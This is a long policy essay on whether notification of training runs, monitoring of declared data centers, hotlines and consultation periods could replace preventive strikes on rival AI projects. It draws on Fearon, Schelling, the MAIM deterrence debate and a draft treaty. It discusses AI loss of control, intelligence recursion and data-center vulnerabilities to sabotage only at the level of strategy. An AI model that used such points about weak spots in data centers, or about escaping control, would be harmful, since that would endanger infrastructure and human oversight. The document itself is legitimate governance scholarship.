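# Notification, monitoring and consultation as alternatives to strikes on rival AI projects

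## Why a state might strike a rival's AI project, and what could be agreed instead

Governments competing in AI may come to see a rival's most advanced project as a danger, and some strategists expect them to consider sabotaging or bombing it before it succeeds. Nuclear rivals faced a similar temptation during the Cold War and reduced it in part through modest agreements to give advance notice of missile launches, allow observation of each other's territory, set up direct lines between capitals and talk in a crisis. Comparable agreements for AI would be warning arrangements, meaning any agreed system of notification, monitoring, hotlines or consultation between rivals. Most of these are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which make a state's actions easier for others to interpret without limiting its forces. It is unclear whether they would give leaders enough time and enough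 reason to hold back.

### What a training run needs, and why that exposes it

An AI model acquires its abilities in a training run, a computation that often occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The industry uses the word "compute" for both the chips and data centers and the amount of calculation they do, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need the most compute. Developers have mostly placed the chips close together because they must constantly exchange results.

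Large AI data centers are hard to overlook. *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits, describes warehouses of chips that consume as much power as small cities. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. An outsider can therefore learn where a rival's compute is. It is harder to learn what the compute is used for, because the same site may run experiments, train a new model or serve ordinary customers, and it looks the same from above in each case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats imagery as one of several verification methods.

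These sites are also fragile. Their fences and cameras are designed to stop intruders on the ground, and much of the essential equipment stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), points out that an attacker who destroys enough of the cooling units can take a data center offline without touching the server halls. Burying the chips would protect the project only partly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that underground construction would take three to five times as long as a standard build and push total spending into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be open to hackers and disloyal insiders. The paper adds that training runs often turn out unpredictably even when nobody interferes, which makes careful sabotage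 harder to detect.

The 2026 fighting in the Gulf showed that data centers can become military targets. On 1 March, drones struck three Amazon sites there, which UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centers in a military operation. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the region by August. Iran's stated reason for its strikes, however, was Amazon's military work, not fear of an AI model in training.

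### What a rival might fear

A state might attack a rival's AI project because it fears the rival will gain a lead nobody can undo. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of such a lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape nuclear retaliation, for instance because its AI had located every submarine and mobile launcher. They think such a monopoly could come from intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If research became ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a state that started that year slightly behind might end it too far behind to catch up.

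The other reason to strike is fear that the rival will lose control of what it builds. An uncontrolled system could harm everyone, almost regardless of what its builder intended. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the default result of a recursion run at full speed, and they worry that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of it rather than fall behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The two governments have more common ground on this fear than on the first, because the builder would suffer too. But they may estimate the risk very differently, and the one that is ahead has a motive to choose the lower estimate.

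Political scientists disagree about how seriously to take the prospect of dominance. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is unlikely to make any state safe from nuclear attack, because its rivals have too many countermeasures. These include decoys, isolated command networks and weapons smuggled in rather than delivered by missile. If he is right, reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden military advantage that would warrant a strike. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for stability than what it can do.

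Leaders would have to hold demanding beliefs to strike a rival's AI project. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, lists them (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Leaders would have to expect an irrevocable shift of power that left them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and to think that force could prevent the shift without setting off a general war that might destroy them anyway. A government that doubts any of this has reason to wait.

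### Preventive and preemptive strikes

An attack of this sort would be a preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage when no attack by the rival is imminent. The term covers cyber sabotage as well as bombing. Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centers, chip foundries, power lines, the models themselves and the people who work on them. A preemptive strike is meant to strike first when a rival's attack seems about to begin. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish the two. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, uses both "preventive sabotage" and "preemptive attack" for action against an AI project.

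The distinction affects how long a government can safely negotiate. One that expects missiles within the hour may lose its forces while it talks, but one that fears what a rival will be able to do next year can usually take a week for talks, at least until the project nears the point that the government regards as too late.

By March 2025, people were already publicly debating attacks on data centers as a way to stop dangerous AI. That month, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence around the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The theory, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, holds that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that states expecting sabotage will be deterred from making one. The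 responses it describes escalate from espionage to covert tampering, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Critics object to basing stability on threats of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, for example, would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### Why states fight when a deal would serve both better

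*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why states fight even though war harms everyone who fights it. Whatever outcome a war would produce, both sides would do better to agree on it beforehand and avoid the fighting. Fearon's theory, published thirty years before he wrote about AGI, shows what a warning arrangement would have to accomplish.

In a simple version of his model, states A and B dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 40 to each side (half of 100, minus 10), so any division that gives A between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than fighting. Changing the odds of victory shifts this range up or down but does not close it. Its width equals the two sides' combined costs, so some acceptable bargain exists whenever fighting costs anything. Mueller notes that some ways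 of attacking AI targets require very little investment. Cheap and deniable sabotage leaves a narrower range of acceptable bargains.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments may still miss the bargain. (He also considers issues that nobody can divide, such as who sits on a throne, but thinks this less persuasive, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really instances of the commitment problem described below.)

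The information problem arises because each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has an incentive to mislead. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to make real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian error by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. An AI developer's government could face a similar problem. It may want to exaggerate its progress to impress a rival or conceal it to avoid sabotage, and the rival, knowing this, will discount whatever it hears.

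The commitment problem can arise even when neither state is mistaken about anything. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a new AI system will raise A's chance of victory from 50 to 90 percent next year. War will then be worth 80 to A, so A will settle for no less than 80, leaving B at most 20, whereas B can expect 40 by fighting today. Both states would prefer a lasting even split, which gives each of them 50, to war now, which gives each of them 40. But next year A will gain by breaking any promise to keep to that split, and no higher authority can hold A to it, so B attacks. A could offer compensation before the shift, but the payment would have to outweigh everything B expects to lose afterwards. On Fearon's account, preventive war between rational states comes from this inability to make a binding promise, not from the growth of a rival's power as such.

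Preemptive war is also a commitment problem, but with a different source. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the model, peace becomes impossible to sustain once the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of war. If the costs are still 10 each, and A has a 65 percent chance of winning if it attacks first but only 40 percent if B does, then A needs at least 55 to stay peaceful and B needs at least 50. Together, that is more than the 100 they have to share. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a case this stark, and he does not find them reasoning this way even in July 1914. He suggests that the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of workable bargains and makes other disputes harder to settle.

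*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both problems to superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. The case for or against warning arrangements depends largely on whether that judgment is right.

### Four arrangements and the time they work with

Four kinds of agreement could stand in place of a strike, alone or in combination.

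- Notification is a message to a rival state before a planned activity, with agreed contents and an agreed minimum lead time. China might tell the United States thirty days ahead that a training run above a certain number of FLOP will begin at a named site.
- Monitoring of declared sites lets the rival, a joint team or a third party observe the data centers that a state has listed as places where large training runs happen. Inspectors might check power and chip records at an American site and report only whether a large run is under way.
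- A hotline is a direct line that officials can use at any hour. A Chinese duty officer might call to ask whether the sudden failure of a data center was an American cyberattack.
- A consultation period is a fixed time during which a state that objects to a rival's project must talk and may not attack. A government alarmed by an announced run might have to set out its objections and negotiate for three weeks.

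An incident channel resembles a hotline but has a narrower purpose, which is to tell another government about an AI accident or a loss of control.

All four depend on decision time, the time between when leaders learn of a threat and the last moment when acting on it would still help. If a government discovers a ninety-day training run on its sixtieth day and believes it must act before the run ends, it has thirty days. Notification can lengthen decision time by informing leaders earlier. Monitoring can too, if inspectors notice something that satellites would miss. A consultation period does not lengthen decision time. It requires a government to spend some of that time on talks, which is tolerable when months remain but dangerous when only days do.

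Warning arrangements mostly provide information, so they are best suited to Fearon's information problem. A government about to sabotage a rival's commercial training run, having mistaken it for a bid for dominance, may hold back once it has received a notice and been able to check it. The check is essential because the rival has an incentive to mislead.

Where the fear is accurate, the same notice confirms it and reveals when and where the activity will take place. To help with the commitment problem, an arrangement would have to expose a broken promise while the other side could still respond, so that breaking it no longer brought an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector, which might do this by examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility is creating a new destabilizing model. They call the idea speculative, and even a perfect inspector would help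 only if its report left the other side enough time to decide how to respond and act.

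## The case for replacing strikes with notification, monitoring and consultation

Supporters of warning arrangements start from Fearon's information problem. A government about to attack a rival's AI project will often be acting on a guess, and some guesses will be wrong. Routine notices would reduce the guesswork, and a working line of communication would let officials ask about anything the notices left unclear. A compulsory period of talks would give leaders an alternative to attacking the project or accepting it.

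### Information without trust

The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about missiles in 1960. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, reprinted 2005) supposes that each superpower feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If both have 100 and both know it, neither needs to build more. But if one knows only that its rival has between 100 and 400, it needs 200 to be safe, and if it builds slightly more than that, a rival with only 100 has to start building too. Schelling warned that the calculation is not this simple for real weapons. He also noted that a state may want to correct a rival's overestimate of its strength, since the overestimate could provoke a crash program that the state would then have to match.

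A government whose companies are training an ordinary commercial model has the same interest in the truth being known, but its word alone would not be enough. Schelling saw this difficulty in the Soviet case, where Moscow would have to supply evidence of the truth without revealing its targets.

Notification, monitoring and consultation don't require good will. Schelling thought that rivals might reach an understanding more easily if both admitted their distrust, and he pointed to ancient rulers who exchanged spies so that authentic information would get through. The rivals' common interest disappears only if one side has already decided to attack.

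The case for a compulsory pause rests on another of his observations, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine: "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm leads to an attack only if someone decides to act on it, so governments should constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

A scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the kind of agreement that supporters have in mind. An American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China fears that Americans will use the system to start an intelligence explosion and threatens war if development continues. The two governments then agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. China might also receive economic benefits or access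 to the previous generation of models.

The scenario is fictional, and its agreement goes further than a warning arrangement would, because it requires the United States to slow its AI development as well as be more open about it. It also begins with a threat of war. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections.

### From Schelling and Halperin to measures for AI

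Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the idea its standard form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their definition of arms control, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the most widely used, holds that the military relationship between enemies involves both conflict and mutual interest. Both sides want to avoid a war neither intends, hold down the costs and risks of competing, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control in this sense is part of military strategy and need not reduce arms. Schelling left open whether rivals should sometimes negotiate for more weapons, provided those weapons could be held back during a crisis.

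In 1960, Schelling proposed several measures that resemble those people now suggest for AI. He argued that rivals should settle beforehand who contacts whom in a crisis, work out what evidence would reassure the other side, and keep inspectors close enough to reach a doubtful site within hours. *Arms Control* (Schelling, 1960) expands the last idea into a Special Surveillance Force. Each superpower would invite the other's observers onto its territory, and they would report home instantly through authentic channels. Schelling thought a severe crisis might suddenly make both governments want "preventive arms control" as an alternative to a war that seemed inevitable. Their success might then depend on whether they had prepared the procedures, staff and equipment in advance.

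The London think tank Chatham House similarly recommends that governments prepare draft agreements and diplomatic back-channels before an AI crisis, because they will have no time to negotiate from scratch during one. One precedent it cites is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a class of refrigerant gases. A US-led draft was ready years before governments had the political will to adopt it.

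Schelling, however, worried mainly about preemption. His measures help against a preventive strike only to the extent that the would-be attacker is mistaken or unsure about the project.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and his co-authors applied confidence-building measures to military AI. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, offered the Cold War practice as one model for managing the risks. Horowitz and Paul Scharre then examined a long list of options in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. They focused on armed forces that deploy unreliable software. Human troops can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous drone follows its programming even when the situation has made its instructions senseless.

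Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" comes closest to a full warning arrangement. It draws on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and on the old law governing the capture of ships in wartime. States would share information about planned deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre point out that such rules could work without anyone inspecting code, because other states can watch how a drone behaves. Other states can't watch a training run in the same way, so a version for AI development would depend much more on monitoring.

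They also report a mixed record outside the Cold War. Border agreements between China and India did not prevent the clashes of 2020 but probably reduced the death toll, since both armies generally avoided using firearms. Attempts at confidence-building in cyberspace have gone badly, partly because the United States, China and Russia do not clearly share an interest in restraint there. That precedent is worrying for AI, where the same three governments might prefer to stay free to spy and sabotage.

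In 2023 OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), propose these measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
- system cards, which document a model's intended uses, limits and test results
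- watermarks and other records of where AI-generated content came from
- joint red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses
- table-top exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis
- sharing of safety datasets and evaluations

Shoker and colleagues prefer such measures to treaties as a starting point because they are easier to negotiate, can change with the technology, and can start on a small scale between states that distrust each other. Companies could carry out many of them without waiting for governments.

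The list does not include notice of training runs. The participants concentrated on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons and escalation through misperception, not on the risk of a state attacking a rival's AI project. They acknowledged weaknesses in their proposals. Outsiders have trouble verifying a system card, and adversaries may have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do. Nobody had settled what would count as an incident. Access to shared data, one of the rewards they considered for states that accept monitoring, might not attract the United States or China, which already have plenty.

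Since then, the measures that companies can take by themselves have advanced the most. Several leading developers opened their models to public red teaming at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, and developers now normally publish system cards with major releases. Governments have done less, apart from general declarations about military AI and a narrow US-Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons.

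Researchers were also slow to work out what the older measures would mean for advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists this as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and turns to confidence-building measures as more practical.

### The nearest thing to a complete proposal

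No published proposal appears to combine notification, declared sites, a direct line and a compulsory pause in order to prevent strikes. The closest is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival, and the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building it. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²².

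Scher and colleagues describe an intermediate stage before that ban, made up largely of warning arrangements. The United States and China would set up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Each year they would confidentially disclose their high-consequence AI systems and the locations and capacities of the data centers involved. They would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. The stated aim is to reduce the risk that either country misreads rapid AI progress as a sign of imminent aggression. Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and do not specify a threshold or lead time for the notices.

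In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a member of the same team, suggests a more modest exchange. States would tell each other where their major AI data centers are and provide updates on the capabilities of unreleased AI systems. Each government could then better judge how close its rival was to something dangerous, and the practice would prepare the way for a stricter agreement.

Domestic law can supply some of the missing detail. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a higher threshold for reporting to the US government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later that year, uses the same figure as the Biden order for a different purpose.

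| Rule | Trigger | What developers report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that they will |
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | Training plans, security measures, test results; location and power of clusters | On an ongoing basis |
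| California, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety documents; serious safety incidents | By the model's release; usually within 15 days of discovering an incident |

China also has a registration system, but it covers services offered to the public. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) explains that providers of recommendation, synthetic-media and generative AI services that can mobilize public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Chinese legal scholars and companies have proposed registration or licensing based on a model's capability or compute, which would be closer to the Western thresholds.

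### What would trigger a notice

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to write down, and developers already know how to calculate it, but it goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year at the slow rate, and under 2 × 10²⁴ at the fast one, which is below even the European threshold. The parties would have to lower the threshold regularly. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a technical body can do this without the parties renegotiating the text, subject to a veto by the governing council.

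Outsiders can check the size of the cluster more easily, but they would learn little about its owner's intentions from a notice that it exists. A very low threshold for notices would not help. The draft treaty places any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under supervision. That threshold may suit a ban, but it would produce far more diplomatic notices than anyone could usefully read.

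Requiring notification when automated AI research starts would address the fear of intelligence recursion most directly. Barnett wants developers to report progress in research automation to their own governments, and governments to exchange updates on AI capabilities. A notification duty tied to automated research would combine these two ideas, though he does not propose one.

Schelling thought informal limits between enemies held best when they followed an obvious difference in kind, such as that between using no nuclear weapons and using some. This is one reason to require notification when AI takes over research rather than when a project passes a compute threshold, which marks only a difference of degree. But laboratories hand over research to AI gradually and out of sight. The best compromise is probably a compute threshold for routine notices, with a separate duty to report when AI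 systems take over a defined share of research.

### What the notice would contain, and when it would arrive

A useful notice would name the site, describe the safeguards, and give the run's start date, expected length, scale and purpose. The annual disclosures that Scher and colleagues describe already cover purpose, capabilities, hardware, location and capacity, but not algorithms or model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). To describe the safeguards, a notice could include the security measures and safety-test results that the 2023 US order required companies to report. A state unwilling to share results might instead describe how it tests its systems without revealing what they can do, as Horowitz and Scharre suggest for military systems.

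Any advance notice implies a start date, and missile-launch notices usually include one. The expected length of the run would be valuable because the recipient could check it against the other figures. A cluster that just meets the old US threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, working at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about three days to complete one of 10²⁵. If a government declared the smaller run and the site then operated at full power for a month, its rival would have good reason to ask why, although other work at the site might explain it.

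The same arithmetic shows why the European deadline would not suit a rival. A developer usually knows from its allocation of chips that a model will cross the threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. If it learned on the first day of a three-day run and used the full two weeks, the notice would arrive long after training had ended. That delay is acceptable to a regulator that supervises models on the market, but a rival worried about the training itself would need notice a set time before the run starts. The US Commerce Department came closer to this in 2024, when it proposed quarterly reports under the executive order that would include activities planned for the following six months, but the order was revoked before the rule took effect.

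Barnett gives another reason for the two governments to talk before training begins. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so it is a large and visible activity. Once trained, the model is a file that could be anywhere and needs only a single cluster of a few chips to run, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

### Who receives it, and what happens after an objection

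The message would have to pass between governments, since a rival state is unlikely to accept a company's word and a company cannot negotiate on its country's behalf. Scher and colleagues' secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials are the obvious route. However, companies build most frontier models, and a government can pass on only what it knows. Barnett warns that a dangerous model could be trained and released without officials learning that it existed. International notification therefore requires a domestic reporting duty, and the revoked order was the closest federal equivalent in the United States.

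A list of declared sites would make the notices easier to interpret. Barnett wants governments to exchange the locations of large data centers, as do Scher and colleagues. The recipient of a notice would then already know the capacity of the site it referred to, and a large facility missing from the list would stand out. Scher and colleagues add that satellite images and electricity consumption can reveal major differences between what a state declares and what it has built. Inspectors might learn more, but inspections would carry some risk to the sites.

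Under the draft treaty, a state with a concern notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and respond with clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state may take it to the treaty's Executive Council and request an inspection. The council can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply, and they say even five may be too long for AI. They do not explain how the council would rule on a dispute between the United States and China, which would be its only initial members.

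Suppose a government gives thirty days' notice of a training run and its rival objects the same day. Under these deadlines, the rival would receive an explanation within five days, leaving 25 days before training starts, enough for a second exchange and perhaps a visit. If the rival objected only on the first day of a three-day run, training would end before the explanation was due.

The draft treaty does not require states to wait for a ruling before they act. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait anyway, and they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A separate article authorizes cyber operations and military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, and allows states to skip the usual diplomatic and economic steps in an emergency. For the procedure to replace strikes, its drafters would have to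 add a promise not to attack during talks. They would also have to decide whether the other side must delay its training run until the talks end, since otherwise the talks would use up the time a state has to decide whether to strike.

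## The case that warnings need a threat of sabotage behind them

A promise not to attack during talks is hard to reconcile with the argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that rivals negotiate because they might be attacked. They expect a superpower to admit inspectors under threat rather than out of good will, because another state can sabotage its AI projects and may do so if it is unsure what they involve. On this view, notification and monitoring depend on deterrence and cannot replace it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the argument against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, six months after the original paper.

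### From threat to inspection

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will threaten each other's most advanced AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. If only one country had AI that could do the work of superhuman scientists and engineers, its rivals could not rely on its assurances. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Rivals also have the means to interfere, since data centers are exposed and most laboratories have lax security. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on competitors' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Governments, they argue, can only choose whether the threats are improvised or follow rules both sides understand.

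A wary state would reject a voluntary halt unless it could detect and stop violations, and no government will hurry to build verification without a strong reason. Proponents argue that deterrence provides both that reason and the means of enforcement. States can rely on their own spies and saboteurs at first, then on shared verification later.

Fearon's model helps show what the threat would add. In the earlier example, B can expect 40 from war now but only 20 once A has its new AI system, and both states would prefer a lasting even split. Suppose B could also sabotage the project at a late stage, without loss to itself and with probability p of success. Waiting would then be worth 50 to B if the sabotage worked and 20 if it failed, or 20 + 30p on average, which is better than war if p is above two-thirds. So a state that is confident it can disable a project later has less reason to start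 a war today, and notices and inspections could make it more confident by showing it what is happening and when.

If A goes ahead, it can expect to gain 30(1 − p) minus the cost of the project. At p = 0.8, the gain before costs is 6, so A will still go ahead if the project costs less than 6. A threat that is reliable enough to make B wait may therefore not be reliable enough to make A stop. In reality, sabotage would also carry a risk for B, possibly a very large one, because A might retaliate.

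### The warning arrangements inside the regime

Several parts of MAIM are warning arrangements, although its designers present them as ways to keep deterrence stable. The most unusual is the escalation ladder, which they want to be publicly understood. If both governments know the order of the rungs, the victim of a minor disruption can recognize it as an objection to a particular project rather than the start of a war, and has a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, an early escalation can signal that a builder has crossed a line. The ladder would then serve partly as a hotline, except that the message would arrive as an attack. Some of the lower rungs, such as cyber sabotage, are already preventive strikes.

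A state that cannot tell a rival's bid for dominance from a chatbot service may attack the wrong data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to separate destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services, and they take the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 as a model. Its members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military forces. Similar openness about data centers would give rivals grounds to leave ordinary services alone. But the precedent does not entirely suit their argument, because the treaty's members accepted the flights without anyone threatening to destroy what was observed. That is closer to Schelling's idea of a shared interest in the truth. The treaty also proved fragile, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

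The paper proposes an AI inspector for closer checks, because a human inspector could learn or leak secrets during a visit. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention location verification, which would confirm where chips are.

Joint off-switches would go further by giving the parties an agreed way to shut a project down. A state that could halt a dangerous project would have little need to sabotage it. But each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch for commercial gain or in an unrelated dispute, which may make off-switches the hardest item on the list to negotiate.

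MAIM has no consultation period. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks about what each side would find intolerable, but their proposal doesn't require an alarmed state to hold back during them.

### Coercion and unreliable intelligence

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in an early critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is what is coercive, and that a state threatening to disrupt it is defending itself. This answer works if the threatened project is a bid for dominance. But a government whose companies were training a commercial model would see only a foreign power demanding access to its data centers, and would be right to call that coercion.

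Whether the threat counts as self-defense therefore depends on what the threatening state knows, and the RAND critics doubt that it will know enough. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for acting. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.

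Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of war. They also concede this to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which argues that states will struggle to observe each other's progress. But they attribute these dangers to the race for superintelligence itself. If states would be tempted to attack on bad information anyway, adding inspections and an agreed escalation ladder can only help.

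That reply is persuasive if governments already see the race as its authors do, but Mazarr reports that they mostly do not. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He allows that a single, obvious threshold could change this. Until then, a declared policy of sabotage might create a danger that neither government is yet planning for, and the inspections meant to offset that danger would come later, if at all.

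### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) compares MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, can be seen coming and is easy to trace. The victim can count on having enough surviving weapons to retaliate with devastating effect. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this in advance. AI development has no such clear trigger, and a rival may be unable to judge how dangerous a system is even when it knows the system exists. Saboteurs may be able to hide their identity. Nobody knows how well sabotage would work, because the builder could repair the damage or move its training elsewhere.

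Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this criticism wrongly holds MAIM to the standards of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state that disables a project in time doesn't need to survive a first strike, and a builder that expects sabotage may be deterred even if it never learns who was responsible.

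They are right that an anonymous attack can set a project back. But they also want early escalations to show the builder what rivals won't tolerate, and anonymous sabotage does this badly. The builder would have to guess who had objected and to what, and might blame the wrong country or an ordinary fault. For an escalation to serve as a warning, the victim needs to know who is responsible.

Retaliation is also harder to leave out than the reply suggests, because the saboteur has to fear it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as evidence that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has brought down the US power grid to find out where the limit lies. If the policy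 does explain that restraint, it may also protect American data centers, which would make China's threat to sabotage them much weaker.

Another of Wildeford and Delaney's objections has weakened since they wrote. They observed that governments regarded training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that these norms would change once officials understood the stakes. The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf broke the taboo, though for other reasons. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* predicts that others will follow Iran's example. According to Just Security, Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates were still not working normally eleven days after the strikes. But none of these strikes involved one nuclear power attacking data centers in another's homeland, which is the threat MAIM needs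 to make credible.

### Where the red line would go

The longest analysis of MAIM's red lines is in David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. He argues that a red line must meet three conditions: the builder can't reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it, the other side can see the crossing, and both know in advance where the line is.

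Hendrycks has offered an intelligence recursion as an example. Abecassis objects that this is about the last moment anyone could react, and that a recursion might move too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Even a slow recursion would be hard to identify, because AI speeds up research gradually. A builder could advance in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

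Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, brings other difficulties. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a limit on AI research ability would also catch programming models. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it considerably after the main training run with further training and better supporting software. A foreign government would have to track these abilities and improvements from a distance.

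Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. Laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people, and governments can clarify a vague warning through regular talks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would ever be shot down.

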